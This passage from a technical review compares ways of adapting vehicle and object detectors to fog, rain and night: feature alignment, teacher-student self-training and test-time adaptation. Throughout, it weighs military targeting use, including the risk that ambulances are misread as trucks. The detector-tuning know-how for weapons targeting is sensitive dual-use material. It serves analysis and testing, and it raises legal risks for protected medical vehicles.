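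Li and colleagues' remedy is a discriminator with a second output, which assigns each pixel to an object class or to the background. Training penalises the generator for every pixel outside the labelled boxes that looks like part of a car, a traffic light or another labelled class. It also pushes the features at those points away from the average features of real night-time objects. On BDD100K, they report a 15.5% improvement in mean average precision, and 31.7% for classes that image translation often adds by mistake, such as traffic lights.

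For military use, added headlights could be a problem even on real vehicles. A translator trained on city streets will tend to add lit headlights, but military vehicles near a front often drive with theirs off. The unlabelled night images would have to show the relevant military targets behaving as they do in the field, and such images are harder to get than footage of traffic.

### Aligning features

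Feature alignment trains the detector to produce similar internal features for clear and foggy images, without changing the images themselves. The later layers, which have learned from labelled clear images, should then work in fog too. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) brought the idea to modern detectors in *Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Object Detection in the Wild*, and most later systems build on their design.

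They attach a small extra network, the domain classifier, to the detector's features. For each patch it estimates the probability p that the image is from the target domain. With d = 1 for a foggy image and d = 0 for a clear one, its loss is

L_dom = −[d · log p + (1 − d) · log(1 − p)]

For a foggy patch, the loss is 0.11 if p is 0.9 and 0.69 if p is 0.5, the equivalent of a coin toss. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to lower this loss. A gradient reversal layer sits between the detector's feature layers and the classifier. It passes features forward unchanged but multiplies the corrections sent back to the feature layers by −1. Each training step therefore makes the classifier better at recognising fog while changing the features to make fog harder to recognise. The usual detection loss on labelled clear images keeps the features useful for finding objects. After training, developers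 delete the classifier, and the detector keeps its original structure.

Chen and colleagues apply this at two levels. Image-level alignment uses a classifier at every position of the feature map to reduce differences that affect the whole scene, such as haze or brightness. Object-level alignment uses a second classifier only on features inside regions the detector proposes as possible objects. A consistency loss penalizes disagreement between the two classifiers. On Foggy Cityscapes, the unadapted Faster R-CNN scored 18.8 AP50. Image-level alignment alone raised this to 25.7, and object-level alignment alone raised it to 26.3. Together they reached 26.6, and adding the consistency loss raised this to 27.6. The two levels evidently correct many of the same errors, since adding one to the other gained less than a point.

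Object-level alignment also depends on the detector proposing reasonably accurate regions. When Chen and colleagues resized the target images so that objects no longer had their usual size, object-level alignment was less robust than image-level alignment, probably because the detector was proposing the wrong regions.

### The Ben-David bound and the mix of objects

The theory behind this method comes from Shai Ben-David and colleagues, who proved a limit on target error in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). For a classifier h that chooses between two classes, the bound is

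target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½ · distance(source, target) + C

Developers can measure the source error with their existing labels. The distance measures how well the best domain classifier of a certain kind can tell source features from target features, from 0 if it can only guess to 2 if it never errs. C is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier of the permitted type could achieve. In words, a model will work in fog if it works in clear weather, foggy and clear features look alike, and one rule can classify both correctly.

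Alignment reduces the distance. Measuring C would require target labels, so alignment methods usually rely on the assumption that C is small. But the bound applies to a fixed set of features, and alignment changes them, which can make C larger.

Suppose people make up 30 of every 100 objects by day and 10 of every 100 at night, and the rest are cars. Alignment makes the overall distribution of features the same at both times, and the classifier makes no errors by day. It therefore labels 30% of objects as people both by day and at night. Only 10% of night objects are people, so at least 20 of every 100 are cars labeled as people, because alignment matched their features to those of people in the daytime images. In the bound, the source error and the distance are both zero, so C must be at least 0.20, even if a perfect common rule existed before alignment.

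The same thing can happen between objects and background. If night images show emptier roads, full image-level alignment has to make some patches of road resemble vehicles. Real systems align much less completely. Chen and colleagues weight their alignment losses at a tenth of the detection loss, so the 20% figure illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast.

Most of the evidence for alignment in fog comes from Foggy Cityscapes, which contains the same streets and objects as Cityscapes. It therefore cannot reveal the problem that arises when the mix of objects differs between the labelled and unlabelled images. In military data, the mix may differ greatly. Labelled images from a training ground could show vehicles in almost every frame, while unlabelled night footage from the area of operations might consist mostly of empty fields.

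### RT-DATR and UniDA3D

Newer systems align features at more points in the network and focus on objects. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *RT-DATR* on RT-DETR, a fast transformer-based detector. Such a detector has a backbone that extracts local features, an encoder that relates distant parts of the scene, and a decoder with several hundred learned vectors, called queries, each used to find one object. RT-DATR has a domain classifier at each stage. In the backbone, alignment gives extra weight to positions inside objects, which are located using labelled boxes in clear images and the detector's own boxes with confidence above 0.5 in foggy ones. In the decoder, a separate query collects domain information so that alignment interferes less with the queries that find objects.

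UniDA3D handles night, rain and fog in a single training run. Wu and colleagues group the queries by predicted class, discard those with confidence below 0.5 and average the rest, then align these class averages between source and target. This partly solves the problem of the changing mix, because each class counts once, however many objects it contains. It works only if the predicted classes are mostly right, since a truck the detector mistakes for a car goes into the wrong average. The system also trains on pseudo-labels, which are its own confident predictions. Wu and colleagues preferred these to the original labels for their synthetic images because translation may have distorted the objects.

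| System | Target images | Unadapted | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN | Foggy Cityscapes | 18.8 | 27.6 |
| RT-DATR, smaller backbone | Foggy Cityscapes | 35.6 | 50.4 |
| RT-DATR, larger backbone | Foggy Cityscapes | 42.6 | 52.7 |
| RT-DATR, larger backbone | BDD100K, daytime | 36.7 | 40.7 |
| UniDA3D | Synthetic night | 26.8 | 45.0 |
| UniDA3D | Synthetic rain | 34.3 | 45.3 |
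| UniDA3D | Synthetic fog | 41.5 | 46.9 |

The first four rows give AP50. UniDA3D's scores are not comparable with these because they are based on matching objects by their distance from the true position.

RT-DATR's gain of almost 15 points with the smaller backbone is large but uneven across classes. Average precision for trains rose from 7.2 to 43.4, and because AP50 counts all eight classes equally, this one class supplied about 30% of the total gain. Backbone alignment was the most useful of the four parts, adding 10 points by itself. The parts' separate gains sum to 24 points, more than the combined gain, so their effects overlap, as in the 2018 system. Adaptation does not slow the detector, which still takes 6.3 milliseconds per image on a T4, a modest data-centre GPU.

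Only the BDD100K row uses real target photographs. It tests a change of city and camera, not of weather, and the gain is 4 points instead of 10. The simulated-fog results may therefore overstate what alignment would recover in the field. The choice of detector matters too, since RT-DETR without adaptation beats the adapted Faster R-CNN in fog by 8 points or more. *Weather-Aware Object Detection Transformer for Domain Adaptation* (2025) tested three other ways of preparing RT-DETR for fog, including a teacher network and an extra stream of foggy images, and none was consistently better than the plain detector.

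For UniDA3D at night, alignment alone raised the score from 26.8 to 41.9, nearly as much as alignment and pseudo-labels did together. The comparison is not exact, because the paper lists the unadapted detector with images twice as wide and twice as high, which would normally favor it. A greater weakness is that the same translator produced both the training and test night images. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic weather may not capture the diversity of real weather, and they leave combinations such as heavy rain at night for later work.

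### Labels for the test

The detector does not change after training, so test results apply to the copy in the vehicle. Unlabelled night images were enough for training, but testers need night images with labelled boxes to measure accuracy and to check whether the translator erased small targets or the alignment confused two classes. An armed force would therefore still have to label some real images from the target conditions and keep them out of training. That is much less work than labelling a full training set, although the results of George and colleagues suggest that developers will want some labelled images for training as well.

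## The case for self-training, and what it does to rare objects

Self-training also finishes before deployment, but it uses the unlabelled images more directly than translation or alignment do. The detector predicts boxes on real night or fog images, then trains on these pseudo-labels as if a person had drawn them. A detector that labels its own training data may learn its own mistakes. Most systems have safeguards against this, but they tend to work better for cars than for rare objects.

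### The teacher and the student

Nearly all recent systems use a design called Mean Teacher. Developers first train a detector on labelled daytime images alone, typically for 20,000 to 50,000 steps. They then make two copies of it, the teacher and the student, and repeat these steps:

1. The teacher receives an unlabelled night image, at most flipped, cropped or resized, and predicts boxes.
2. A selection rule turns the predictions into pseudo-labels, usually by keeping boxes that score above 0.8.
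3. The student receives a strongly altered copy of the same image, with shifted colours, added blur or blanked-out patches. The optimiser adjusts the student's weights to bring its predictions closer to the pseudo-labels. In the same step, the student usually also trains on daytime images with human labels.
4. The teacher's weights move a little towards the student's:

θ_teacher = α · θ_teacher + (1 − α) · θ_student

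Here θ stands for all the weights of a network. A common value of α is 0.9996, so the teacher's weights move 0.04% of the way toward the student's at each step and need about 1,700 steps to close half the gap. One bad batch of images therefore hardly affects the teacher, but an error that persists in the student for thousands of steps does.

Strongly altering the student's images matters a great deal, because if both networks received the same picture, they would make nearly the same predictions and the student would have little to learn. When Kay and colleagues only flipped and resized the student's images in tests on Foggy Cityscapes, they obtained 52.6 AP50, below the source-only model's 59.1. Shifting the colours raised the score to 59.0, and also blanking out patches raised it to 63.1.

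### Hard and soft pseudo-labels

Suppose the teacher gives a dim shape a 60% chance of being a truck, 30% of being a car and 10% of being background. With a threshold of 0.8, the selection rule discards the box. Developers call labels made this way hard labels, because each box counts either fully or not at all. With soft labels, the student learns to reproduce the three percentages.

Soft and hard labels can push the student in opposite directions. If the student already agrees with the teacher, soft labels leave its scores unchanged. Under hard labels, the region has no box, so training may treat it as background. If it does, the student's background probability of 0.1 gives a loss of −log 0.1 = 2.3, and the optimiser lowers the truck score.

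Soft labels preserve the teacher's uncertainty but do not reduce it, so if the teacher wrongly scores "car" highest, the student still learns from that error. Kay and colleagues found little difference between the two label types in simulated fog, measuring 63.7 with hard labels and 64.0 with soft ones. The choice seems to matter more at night, when the teacher starts out less reliable.

### Learning from real night images

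Supporters' main argument is that the student trains on real target images, which contain the camera's actual noise, the glare of actual lamps and the wet roads that a rain formula leaves out. Self-training also needs no image generator, which could delete pedestrians or add tail lights. Some systems do add daytime images darkened by formula, but replacing the formula with a learned generator may reduce accuracy. In a test described in the supplement to *Debiased Teacher for Day-to-Night Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, replacing the formulas in such a system lowered accuracy by 3.6 points with a diffusion model and by 6.0 points with a relative of CycleGAN.

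Self-training also compares well with feature alignment. Kay and colleagues found that in simulated fog, alignment alone scored 61.7, self-training alone 63.7, and the two together 63.9. At night, adding alignment can reduce the gain from self-training. When Kennerley, Wang and colleagues (2023) added a domain classifier to their self-training system in *2PCNet*, its score fell from 46.4 to 44.5. They suspect that alignment suppresses features useful only in the dark.

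Some evidence also comes from real bad weather. In *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and Waslander (2025) trained Adaptive Teacher, a 2022 system that combines self-training with alignment, on 400 unlabelled ACDC images for each condition. Compared with a source-only model, AP50 rose from 19.7 to 29.5 at night and from 46.3 to 55.2 in snow, but rose by only one point in fog and hardly changed in rain. Each test set had about 100 images, so the small differences in fog and rain mean little, but the gains at night and in snow are large.

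### How a missed object becomes background

During training, a detector such as Faster R-CNN compares its candidate regions with the labelled boxes. Regions that overlap a box well enough count as objects, and the rest count as background. This works when people have labelled every object. With hard pseudo-labels, an ambulance that the teacher scored at 0.78 has no box, so the student learns to treat that part of the image as background. The teacher's weights then move toward the student's, and it gives the next ambulance a lower score. Researchers call this confirmation bias because the system's errors produce training data that reinforce them.

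An invented example shows how a small initial difference can grow. At night, the teacher scores five cars at 0.95, 0.91, 0.87, 0.83 and 0.77, and five ambulances at 0.89, 0.83, 0.78, 0.72 and 0.66. The threshold for a label is 0.8. After each round, every score in a class rises by 0.02 for each object in the class that received a label and falls by 0.02 for each that did not, up to a maximum of 0.99.

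| Round | Cars labelled | Average car score | Ambulances labelled | Average ambulance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 5 | 0.87 | 2 of 5 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 5 of 5 | 0.92 | 2 of 5 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 5 of 5 | 0.98 | 1 of 5 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 5 of 5 | 0.99 | 0 of 5 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.99 | 0 of 5 | 0.58 |

The classes' scores were only 0.09 apart at the start. By the fourth round the teacher has stopped labelling ambulances, although it initially found two, and each further round makes recovery less likely. In a real system, the labelled daytime images raise the scores again, so the decline is usually slower and may stop. Rare classes are more exposed because they have fewer daytime examples to counter the decline, and because the detector tends to be less confident about them to begin with.

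Kennerley and colleagues observed such a spiral when they adapted a daytime detector to night on BDD100K. A plain Mean Teacher improved at first, then fell rapidly and finished at 31.7, more than nine points below the source-only model's 41.1. The false labels were mostly small boxes in dark or glaring parts of the picture. *History-aware adaptive teacher for cross-domain object detection* likewise warns that existing teacher-student frameworks have no safeguard against irreversible collapse, a danger that also affects detectors that adapt during use.

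Pseudo-labels can also be present but wrong. Lavoie and colleagues trained a detector on Cityscapes, then counted its confident pseudo-labels on BDD100K's daytime images. The teacher labelled trucks, buses and motorcycles poorly from the start, and further self-training made it worse. More and more of its confident "car" boxes lay on trucks and buses, or on nothing. Counting boxes would not reveal these errors, because a mislabelled object still has a box.

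### Night results class by class

2PCNet was an early attempt to stop the spiral at night. It combines the teacher's confident boxes with the regions that the student proposes, and the teacher gives soft labels to the whole set. 2PCNet weights each label by the teacher's highest class score, so a label with a top score of 0.55 counts 55% as much as a certain one. This raised the score from 31.7 with a plain Mean Teacher to 45.2. Adding artificial glare, noise and blur to the daytime images, and temporarily shrinking the student's night images so that it trained on small objects, brought the score to 46.4. Every class on BDD100K scored higher than with the source-only model.

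The result was less even in harsher conditions. Cui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Debiased Teacher for Day-to-Night Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, tested 2PCNet and their own system on TDND, a driving dataset that includes heavy rain and snow. They used 1,916 labelled daytime images and 7,663 unlabelled night images. The scores are AP50.

| Class | Source-only | 2PCNet | Debiased Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
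| Car | 56.3 | 77.4 | 79.8 |
| Person | 30.3 | 39.3 | 48.3 |
| Bus | 32.3 | 52.5 | 57.6 |
| Minibus | 12.8 | 8.4 | 20.9 |
| Truck | 20.6 | 10.5 | 40.8 |
| Traffic sign | 28.8 | 25.9 | 32.8 |
| Average | 30.2 | 35.6 | 46.7 |

With 2PCNet, the average score rose by more than five points, but the truck score fell by half and the minibus score by a third. Someone who saw only the average would have approved the adapted model. Debiased Teacher improved every class, which shows that the drop in the truck score was avoidable, even in the dark.

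Which class loses accuracy depends on the method. SOCCER, a competing system in the same comparison, nearly doubled the truck score to 38.7 but reduced the score for people from 30.3 to 17.4. Its average score was still seven points above the source-only model's. In Kennerley and colleagues' experiments on BDD100K, another teacher-student system, TDD, raised the car score slightly, from 66.6 to 68.4, but lowered the motorcycle score from 32.8 to 16.5 and the truck score from 47.8 to 33.3.

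Published averages for BDD100K need particular care because papers calculate them differently. Kennerley and colleagues list nine class scores for the source-only model that sum to 410.6, but give an average of 41.1. They evidently divided by ten, presumably because the dataset has a tenth class on which the model scored zero. Cui and colleagues repeat the 41.1 beside their own result of 50.9, which is roughly an average over nine classes. The source-only model averages 45.6 over the same nine classes, so the apparent gain falls from almost ten points to between five and six.

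The same problem affects a recent result. *Domain-adaptive nighttime object detection method with photometric alignment* (Sang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 50.0 at night, against 45.8 for 2PCNet. But the nine class scores in the paper's table average 50.4 and 50.1, which reduces the gain from 4.2 points to 0.3. Scores for pedestrians, riders, trucks and bicycles rose by two to three points each, while the score for motorcycles fell from 37.0 to 30.8.

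### Different thresholds for different classes

The most direct remedy is to lower the threshold for classes to which the teacher gives low confidence scores. In the example above, a threshold of 0.7 for ambulances would give four of the five a label in the first round. Their scores would then rise by 0.06, and all five would pass in the second. But a lower threshold could also admit more mistakes, such as white delivery vans labelled as ambulances, and the same loop would reinforce them.

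Debiased Teacher therefore tries instead to keep cars from dominating the training data. It sets every threshold between 0.80 and 0.95, with the strictest ones for the classes that the teacher scores most confidently. To estimate this confidence, it runs the teacher on darkened daytime images, for which correct labels exist. It then restores any rejected box that scores above 0.5 if the teacher and the student agree on its class and their boxes overlap by at least 0.6. The supplement reports that the two steps together made the pseudo-labels about four points more accurate on TDND. The finished detector improved only slightly. Across three datasets, the thresholds added 0.2 to 0.8 points to the average and the restored boxes another 0.2 to 1.1.

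Zhang, Xu and Agrawal (2026), in *Simple Supervision Is Hard to Beat*, found even less consistent effects. They tried two ways of setting class-specific thresholds in four self-training systems on Foggy Cityscapes, guided by a small set of human labels. The average score changed by −0.5 to +3.7 points, depending on the system. Restoring objects that the teacher had probably missed was riskier, and in one system it cut the score for trains from 49.4 to 20.4. The systems adapted without the original training images, which help stabilise training, so these swings may be larger than usual.

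A less drastic option is to stop treating doubtful regions as background. *Adapt, Label, Distill* (2026) keeps low-confidence boxes as "uncertain", which interrupts the feedback loop in which a detector misses an ambulance and is then trained to treat it as empty road.

### Showing the student more rare objects

Class-aware sampling changes how often the student sees each class. Debiased Teacher cuts objects out of darkened daytime images, where the labels are correct, and pastes them into real night images. It also pastes objects in the other direction, using pseudo-labels. If r_i is the share of all objects that belong to class i, the probability of choosing that class for pasting is

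p_i = (1 − r_i)⁴ / Σ (1 − r_j)⁴

Suppose cars make up 80% of objects, trucks 15% and ambulances 5%. Their numerators are 0.0016, 0.522 and 0.815, so ambulances make up 61% of the pasted objects, trucks 39% and cars about 0.1%.

This weighting helped far more than the thresholds did. Pasting without it lowered the average by about a point on all three datasets, because it mostly added more of the common classes. With the weighting, the average rose by 2.2 points on BDD100K, 2.8 on the simulated SHIFT dataset and 7.2 on TDND. *Balanced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation* (2025) also reports that self-training severely reduced performance on classes such as rider and bicycle, and that changing how often training uses each class helped the rare ones considerably. The methods in *CAT* (2024) and *Context Aware Grounded Teacher for Source Free Object Detection* (2025) track which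 classes the detector confuses and use this to choose which objects to mix or insert.

Balancing the classes can reduce accuracy on common objects. When Cui and colleagues retrained 2PCNet on their own split of BDD100K, it scored 31.1 on motorcycles and 68.6 on cars. Debiased Teacher scored 45.7 on motorcycles but 63.2 on cars, below the 66.6 reported for the source-only model. *Unsupervised Long-Tailed Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an extreme form of this trade-off in image classification, where methods that force every class to have the same number of pseudo-labels greatly reduce accuracy on the common ones.

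### Correct labels from elsewhere

Unlike changes to thresholds and sampling, which only reuse the teacher's own predictions, some remedies add labels that do not depend on the teacher. The simplest is source replay, in which the detector keeps training on the labelled daytime images throughout adaptation. Most systems use it. When Kay and colleagues left these images out, the score in simulated fog fell from 64.5 to 59.3, almost exactly that of a detector without adaptation. They got the best results when daytime images made up half of each batch. Replay protects rare classes only to the extent that the daytime images contain them.

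Lavoie and colleagues instead replaced the teacher with a much larger model, the largest version of DINOv2, which has 1.1 billion weights learned from a vast collection of unlabelled pictures. They kept those weights fixed and trained only a detection stage on top, using Cityscapes labels. This model labelled every target image once, before the student's training began, so the student's errors could not feed back into the labels. Changing only the labeller raised the student's score on BDD100K's daytime images from 35.3 to 47.8. When they switched back to the student's own teacher after a short period, accuracy declined steadily.

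On ACDC's images of real bad weather, the outside labeller improved on Adaptive Teacher by 6 to 7 points in fog and at night, and by 1 to 2 in rain and snow. Some rare classes still scored low in rain, with riders at 6 to 8 and bicycles at 1 to 7 across all three training runs. Scores for rare classes can also vary widely between runs. Adaptive Teacher scored 34.0, 30.6 and 11.6 for trains at night in three runs with identical settings, probably because the test set contains very few trains.

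People can also label a few target images. Zhang and colleagues drew 5% of the foggy training images at random, about 150 pictures, and added their human labels to the ordinary training loss. The four systems gained between 4.7 and 8.3 points. In the one system with results listed for every class, trucks, buses and trains improved by 7 to 8 points, compared with 3 for people and 5 for cars. Even labels for 1% of the images, about 30 pictures, added almost two points. On real daytime images from BDD100K, self-training alone had lowered one system's score from 26.2 to 21.1, and adding the 5% of labels raised it to 39.4. None of the ten more elaborate ways of using the same labels was consistently better than simply training on them. For an armed force that has to label some target images for testing anyway, a second small set for training looks worth the effort.

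### An ambulance among trucks

None of these studies used military images, so applying their results to military data is an inference. In a military dataset, a rare class may matter most. An ambulance may appear once among hundreds of trucks, and an uncommon missile launcher even less often. Both resemble trucks at night. *Context Aware Grounded Teacher* found that detectors often mistake rare classes for similar common ones, so self-training would probably teach a detector to label some ambulances as trucks with high confidence instead of missing them. That may be the worse error, because the law of war protects medical vehicles and an operator would see a plausible box with a high score.

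Testers would not see this loss in the average score. If the test labels treat ambulances as a kind of truck, scores for each class would not show it either, because an ambulance marked "truck" would count as correct. The testers would need a separate ambulance class and enough examples to measure it. If a detector finds 12 of 20 ambulances, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Random samples of footage from the front would seldom include even 20, so an armed force would probably have to photograph its own ambulances and captured or replica launchers at night and in bad weather, and label those images by hand.

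## The case for adapting while the detector is in use

Every method of adapting before fielding needs images of the target conditions in advance. Supporters of test-time adaptation object that weather is too changeable for this. A drone may take off in sunshine, fly into fog and return after dark, and there may be no images of its route in such fog. Cao, Li and colleagues (2024) make the same point about cars in *Exploring Test-Time Adaptation for Object Detection in Continually Changing Environments*, since a car can meet fog, night, rain and snow on a single journey.

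The detector usually predicts boxes for a new image or small batch, then adjusts some of its weights to suit those images, without access to the training set. The adjustment therefore helps only with later images. Methods differ mainly in which parts of the network they adjust and what they use in place of labels.

### Recomputing normalisation statistics

The simplest method involves no training. A normalisation layer handles each channel, the grid of responses from one filter, separately:

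z = (x − μ) / σ, output = γ · z + β

Here x is the filter's response at one position, μ and σ are the channel's mean and spread, and γ and β are a scale and a shift learned in training. An ordinary detector uses the μ and σ that its developers stored after training. An adapting one can replace them with values computed from the images it is processing.

Suppose one filter responds to edges. On clear images its responses have a mean of 4 and a spread of 2, and fog cuts every response to a quarter. With γ at 1 and β at 0, the layer gives these outputs:

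| Image and statistics | Mean, spread | Car edge | Plain road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, stored | 4, 2 | 8 → 2 | 3 → −0.5 |
| Fog, stored | 4, 2 | 2 → −1 | 0.75 → −1.6 |
| Fog, recomputed | 1, 0.5 | 2 → 2 | 0.75 → −0.5 |

Most networks then set negative values to zero, so the car's edge disappears with the stored statistics. Recomputing the statistics restores the edge exactly.

The repair is perfect only because this imaginary fog weakened every response equally. Real fog affects distant objects more. In the earlier example, contrast fell to 67% at 20 metres and to 14% at 100. Two edge responses of 8, one at each distance, would become 5.4 and 1.1, and no single mean and spread can turn both back into the same number. The statistics also depend on the scene. A clear picture of an empty field may also have a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.5, and recomputing would then amplify a tuft of grass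 until it resembled the edge of a car. A drone that spends an hour over farmland before reaching a road would be exposed to this error.

Blending the stored values with the new ones is a partial remedy. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020), which proposes recomputing the statistics as a simple baseline for image classifiers, treats the stored values as a starting estimate. If the stored mean of 4 and the new mean of 1 are given equal weight, the layer uses 2.5.

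Recomputing the statistics has often made detectors worse. In *Test-Time Adaptive Object Detection with Foundation Model*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that it cut a Faster R-CNN's average AP50 from 30.5 to 15.0 on Pascal-C, a set of everyday photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage. In the simulated fog, the score fell from 64.2 to 35.3. The harm was smaller on real bad weather from ACDC, where Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Test-time Adaptive Object Detection via Sensitivity-Guided Pruning*, tested DUA, a method that updates the statistics gradually. Its average fell from 22.0 to 21.1 over ten passes through the images. Small batches are one likely cause. Song, Kim and Hwang (2026) point out in *CD-Buffer* that methods of this type need enough images to estimate the statistics well, and detectors usually process only a few at a time.

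### Tent and entropy minimisation

*Tent* (2020) introduced a way to train on unlabelled images by making the model's predictions more decisive. It measures indecision by entropy:

H = −Σ p_c · log p_c

where p_c is the probability the model gives to class c. If a region scores 0.6 for car, 0.3 for truck and 0.1 for background, the entropy is 0.90. If the scores shift to 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, it drops to 0.39. After each batch, the optimiser adjusts the network slightly to lower the average entropy.

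Tent changes only the scale γ and shift β of each normalisation layer, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023). These make up about 53,000 of the roughly 25 million weights in ResNet-50, the backbone in many of these experiments. This leaves the filters unchanged and limits how much one bad batch can alter the model.

The weakness is that a confident prediction can be wrong. If the region above had contained a truck, the shift toward "car" would have lowered the entropy just as much. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), another survey, warns that errors can accumulate over repeated updates, and that in the worst case the model collapses and gives nearly the same answer everywhere. EATA, a later method, skips high-entropy images because training on them can harm the model.

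In the comparison by Gao and colleagues, Tent lowered the Faster R-CNN's average on Pascal-C to 8.3, further than recomputing the statistics did. *Improving Batch Normalization with Test-Time Adaptation for Robust Object Detection in Self-Driving* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that traditional test-time methods often make large driving models worse. Its own method gives the normalisation layer extra trainable parameters that adjust the layer's statistics to the input, and filters out unstable samples. The largest improvement was about 10% on NuScenes-C, a driving dataset with artificial damage.

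### Matching features to stored statistics

ActMAD, which Mirza, Soneira and colleagues (2022) introduced, replaces the goal of confidence with a fixed reference. Before fielding, developers record the mean and variance of the network's features on clear images. In the field, the optimiser adjusts the weights until the features of incoming images have similar statistics:

L_align = Σ (|μ_now − μ_stored| + |v_now − v_stored|)

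Here v is the variance, the square of the spread. For the edge filter above, the mismatch in fog before any correction is |1 − 4| + |0.25 − 4| = 6.75. Recomputing the normalisation would only rescale this channel, but ActMAD can also change the filters because it updates every weight in the network. Mirza and colleagues report that ActMAD improved on earlier approaches by 15.4% when a detector trained on KITTI, a German driving dataset, was used in simulated fog.

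ActMAD's stored statistics describe features, not objects, so if the mix of objects changes, its loss could fall while detection gets worse. The same problem can affect feature alignment done before fielding.

### Adding modules and switching off channels

Changing every weight also risks damaging what the detector already does well. Several newer methods keep most of the original weights fixed and train small modules beside them. Each module takes the same features as a block of the network, applies a few small filters and adds the result to the block's output. If the module's output starts near zero, the detector at first behaves as before. BufferTTA (2025) trains these modules by minimising entropy. WHW (2024) trains them by matching features to stored statistics, for the whole image and for regions that may contain objects.

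Wang and colleagues take the opposite approach and remove features. They deleted the channels of a Cityscapes detector one at a time, then tested it on clear and on artificially damaged images. Some channels turned out to help on clear images but to hurt on damaged ones. Their method tries to find these channels while the detector is running:

1. It compares each channel's features with the stored clear-weather average, over the whole image and again inside regions that probably contain an object. The larger the difference, the more sensitive the channel.
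2. It adds a penalty, weighted by this sensitivity, on each channel's scale γ. A channel with four times the sensitivity of another faces four times the penalty.
3. If γ falls below 0.05, the detector skips the channel. The penalty stops once 10% of channels are off.
4. At that point, each switched-off channel also has a 1% chance per step of returning with its original scale, in case it has become useful again.

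Over ten passes through ACDC's snow, rain, night and fog images, AP50 averaged 24.2 with adaptation and 22.0 without it. Switching channels off added little accuracy. On damaged Cityscapes images, the unadapted detector averaged 4.5, matching the features alone raised the score to 10.9, and the full method reached 11.4. Switching channels off without regard to their sensitivity lowered it to 8.8. The stronger argument for switching channels off is that it reduced computation by about 10%.

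### CD-Buffer

Song and colleagues found that adding modules and switching off channels work best in different weather. In simulated fog with 30 metres of visibility, switching off channels scored 23.9 AP50, compared with 14.5 for BufferTTA, which adds modules. At 375 metres, BufferTTA led by 73.7 to 70.6. A plausible reason is that a small correction can repair a slightly altered feature but not a badly damaged one. Running both methods side by side gave scores between the two. CD-Buffer instead links them through one measurement.

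For every channel, CD-Buffer computes a discrepancy D, again the average difference from stored clear-weather features in the whole image and in likely objects. Each channel also has a score, which starts at the size of its γ. The loss includes a penalty of D times the score, so it pushes the score down six times as hard for a channel with D = 3 as for one with D = 0.5. The detector switches off the 5% of channels with the lowest scores. Small modules add corrections, which are strongest for the channels with the lowest scores. A badly shifted channel thus loses its original signal and receives a large replacement, while a stable one stays nearly the same. The optimiser trains the modules, the scores and the normalisation layers' scales and shifts, mainly to match the stored means and variances.

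The main test on real weather used a Faster R-CNN trained on Cityscapes and then adapted separately to each condition in ACDC. The scores are AP50.

| Method | Fog | Snow | Rain | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 16.50 | 11.04 | 7.82 | 4.83 |
| ActMAD | 18.39 | 10.56 | 9.78 | 5.56 |
| Channel switching | 19.76 | 14.93 | 11.59 | 6.39 |
| WHW | 23.41 | 16.99 | 12.52 | 6.73 |
| BufferTTA | 24.16 | 17.18 | 11.70 | 6.98 |
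| CD-Buffer | 24.45 | 15.41 | 13.71 | 8.92 |

CD-Buffer improved on the unadapted detector in all four conditions and nearly doubled its score at night. The older BufferTTA did better in snow, and the two scored almost the same in fog. ActMAD lowered the score in snow. A night score of 8.92 is still far too low for practical use, because a detector with that score misses most objects or ranks false alarms above them.

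The scores are low partly because the starting model was weak, reaching only 24.75 on clear Cityscapes images. Cao and colleagues also trained a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone on Cityscapes, which scored 18.7 on ACDC's night images before any adaptation, twice CD-Buffer's score after adaptation. A weak detector may have more easy errors to correct, so the near-doubling from 4.83 does not show that a good detector would gain as much.

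The gains were large in artificial weather on KITTI, where the starting model was much stronger. CD-Buffer raised AP50 from 21.3 to 44.8 with 50 metres of visibility and from 50.5 to 68.4 with 150 metres. In the heaviest simulated rain, it raised AP50 from 47.1 to 63.2, but WHW scored slightly higher in the two lighter rains. Song and colleagues also tried the method on a transformer-based detector, whose score in the heaviest rain rose from 15.3 to 28.1, so it works on more than one type of network.

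Song and colleagues then added the parts one by one in dense fog on Foggy Cityscapes. Adapting the normalisation layers alone scored 8.69, below the unadapted detector's 11.87. The score was 16.81 with guided channel switching, 18.66 with added modules, and 18.74 with both, only 0.08 points more than with the modules alone. They attribute this small difference to the fog being mild. In thicker KITTI fog, with 30 metres of visibility, removing channel switching lowered the score by 1.2 points, and at 150 metres removing the modules lowered it by 2.6. These losses are small compared with the total gains, so either component could provide most of the benefit.

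CD-Buffer also requires batches of images and feature statistics computed over the entire training set. It was run on batches of 16 images from varied street scenes. Sixteen consecutive video frames cover about half a second and look nearly the same, so they would show a narrower range of conditions. An armed force would not need to carry the training images, but it would have to get the statistics from whoever trained the model.

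The full version slowed the detector from 73 frames a second to 16 on a workstation GPU. A lighter version, which adapts only the first stage of the backbone, ran at 36. On ACDC, it was a little less accurate than the full version in fog and at night but more accurate in snow and rain, where it scored 16.97 and 15.15.

### Ten rounds of fog

A detector that adapts while in use has to keep doing so for longer than one test set. Song and colleagues tested KITTI detectors in simulated fog, with visibility rising from 50 to 75 to 150 metres, then repeated the cycle ten times without resetting the weights. The scores below are for the lightest fog in each cycle.

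| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 50.45 | 50.45 | 50.45 | 50.45 |
| BufferTTA | 52.11 | 52.24 | 54.06 | 58.85 |
| Channel switching | 60.15 | 62.02 | 62.05 | 57.79 |
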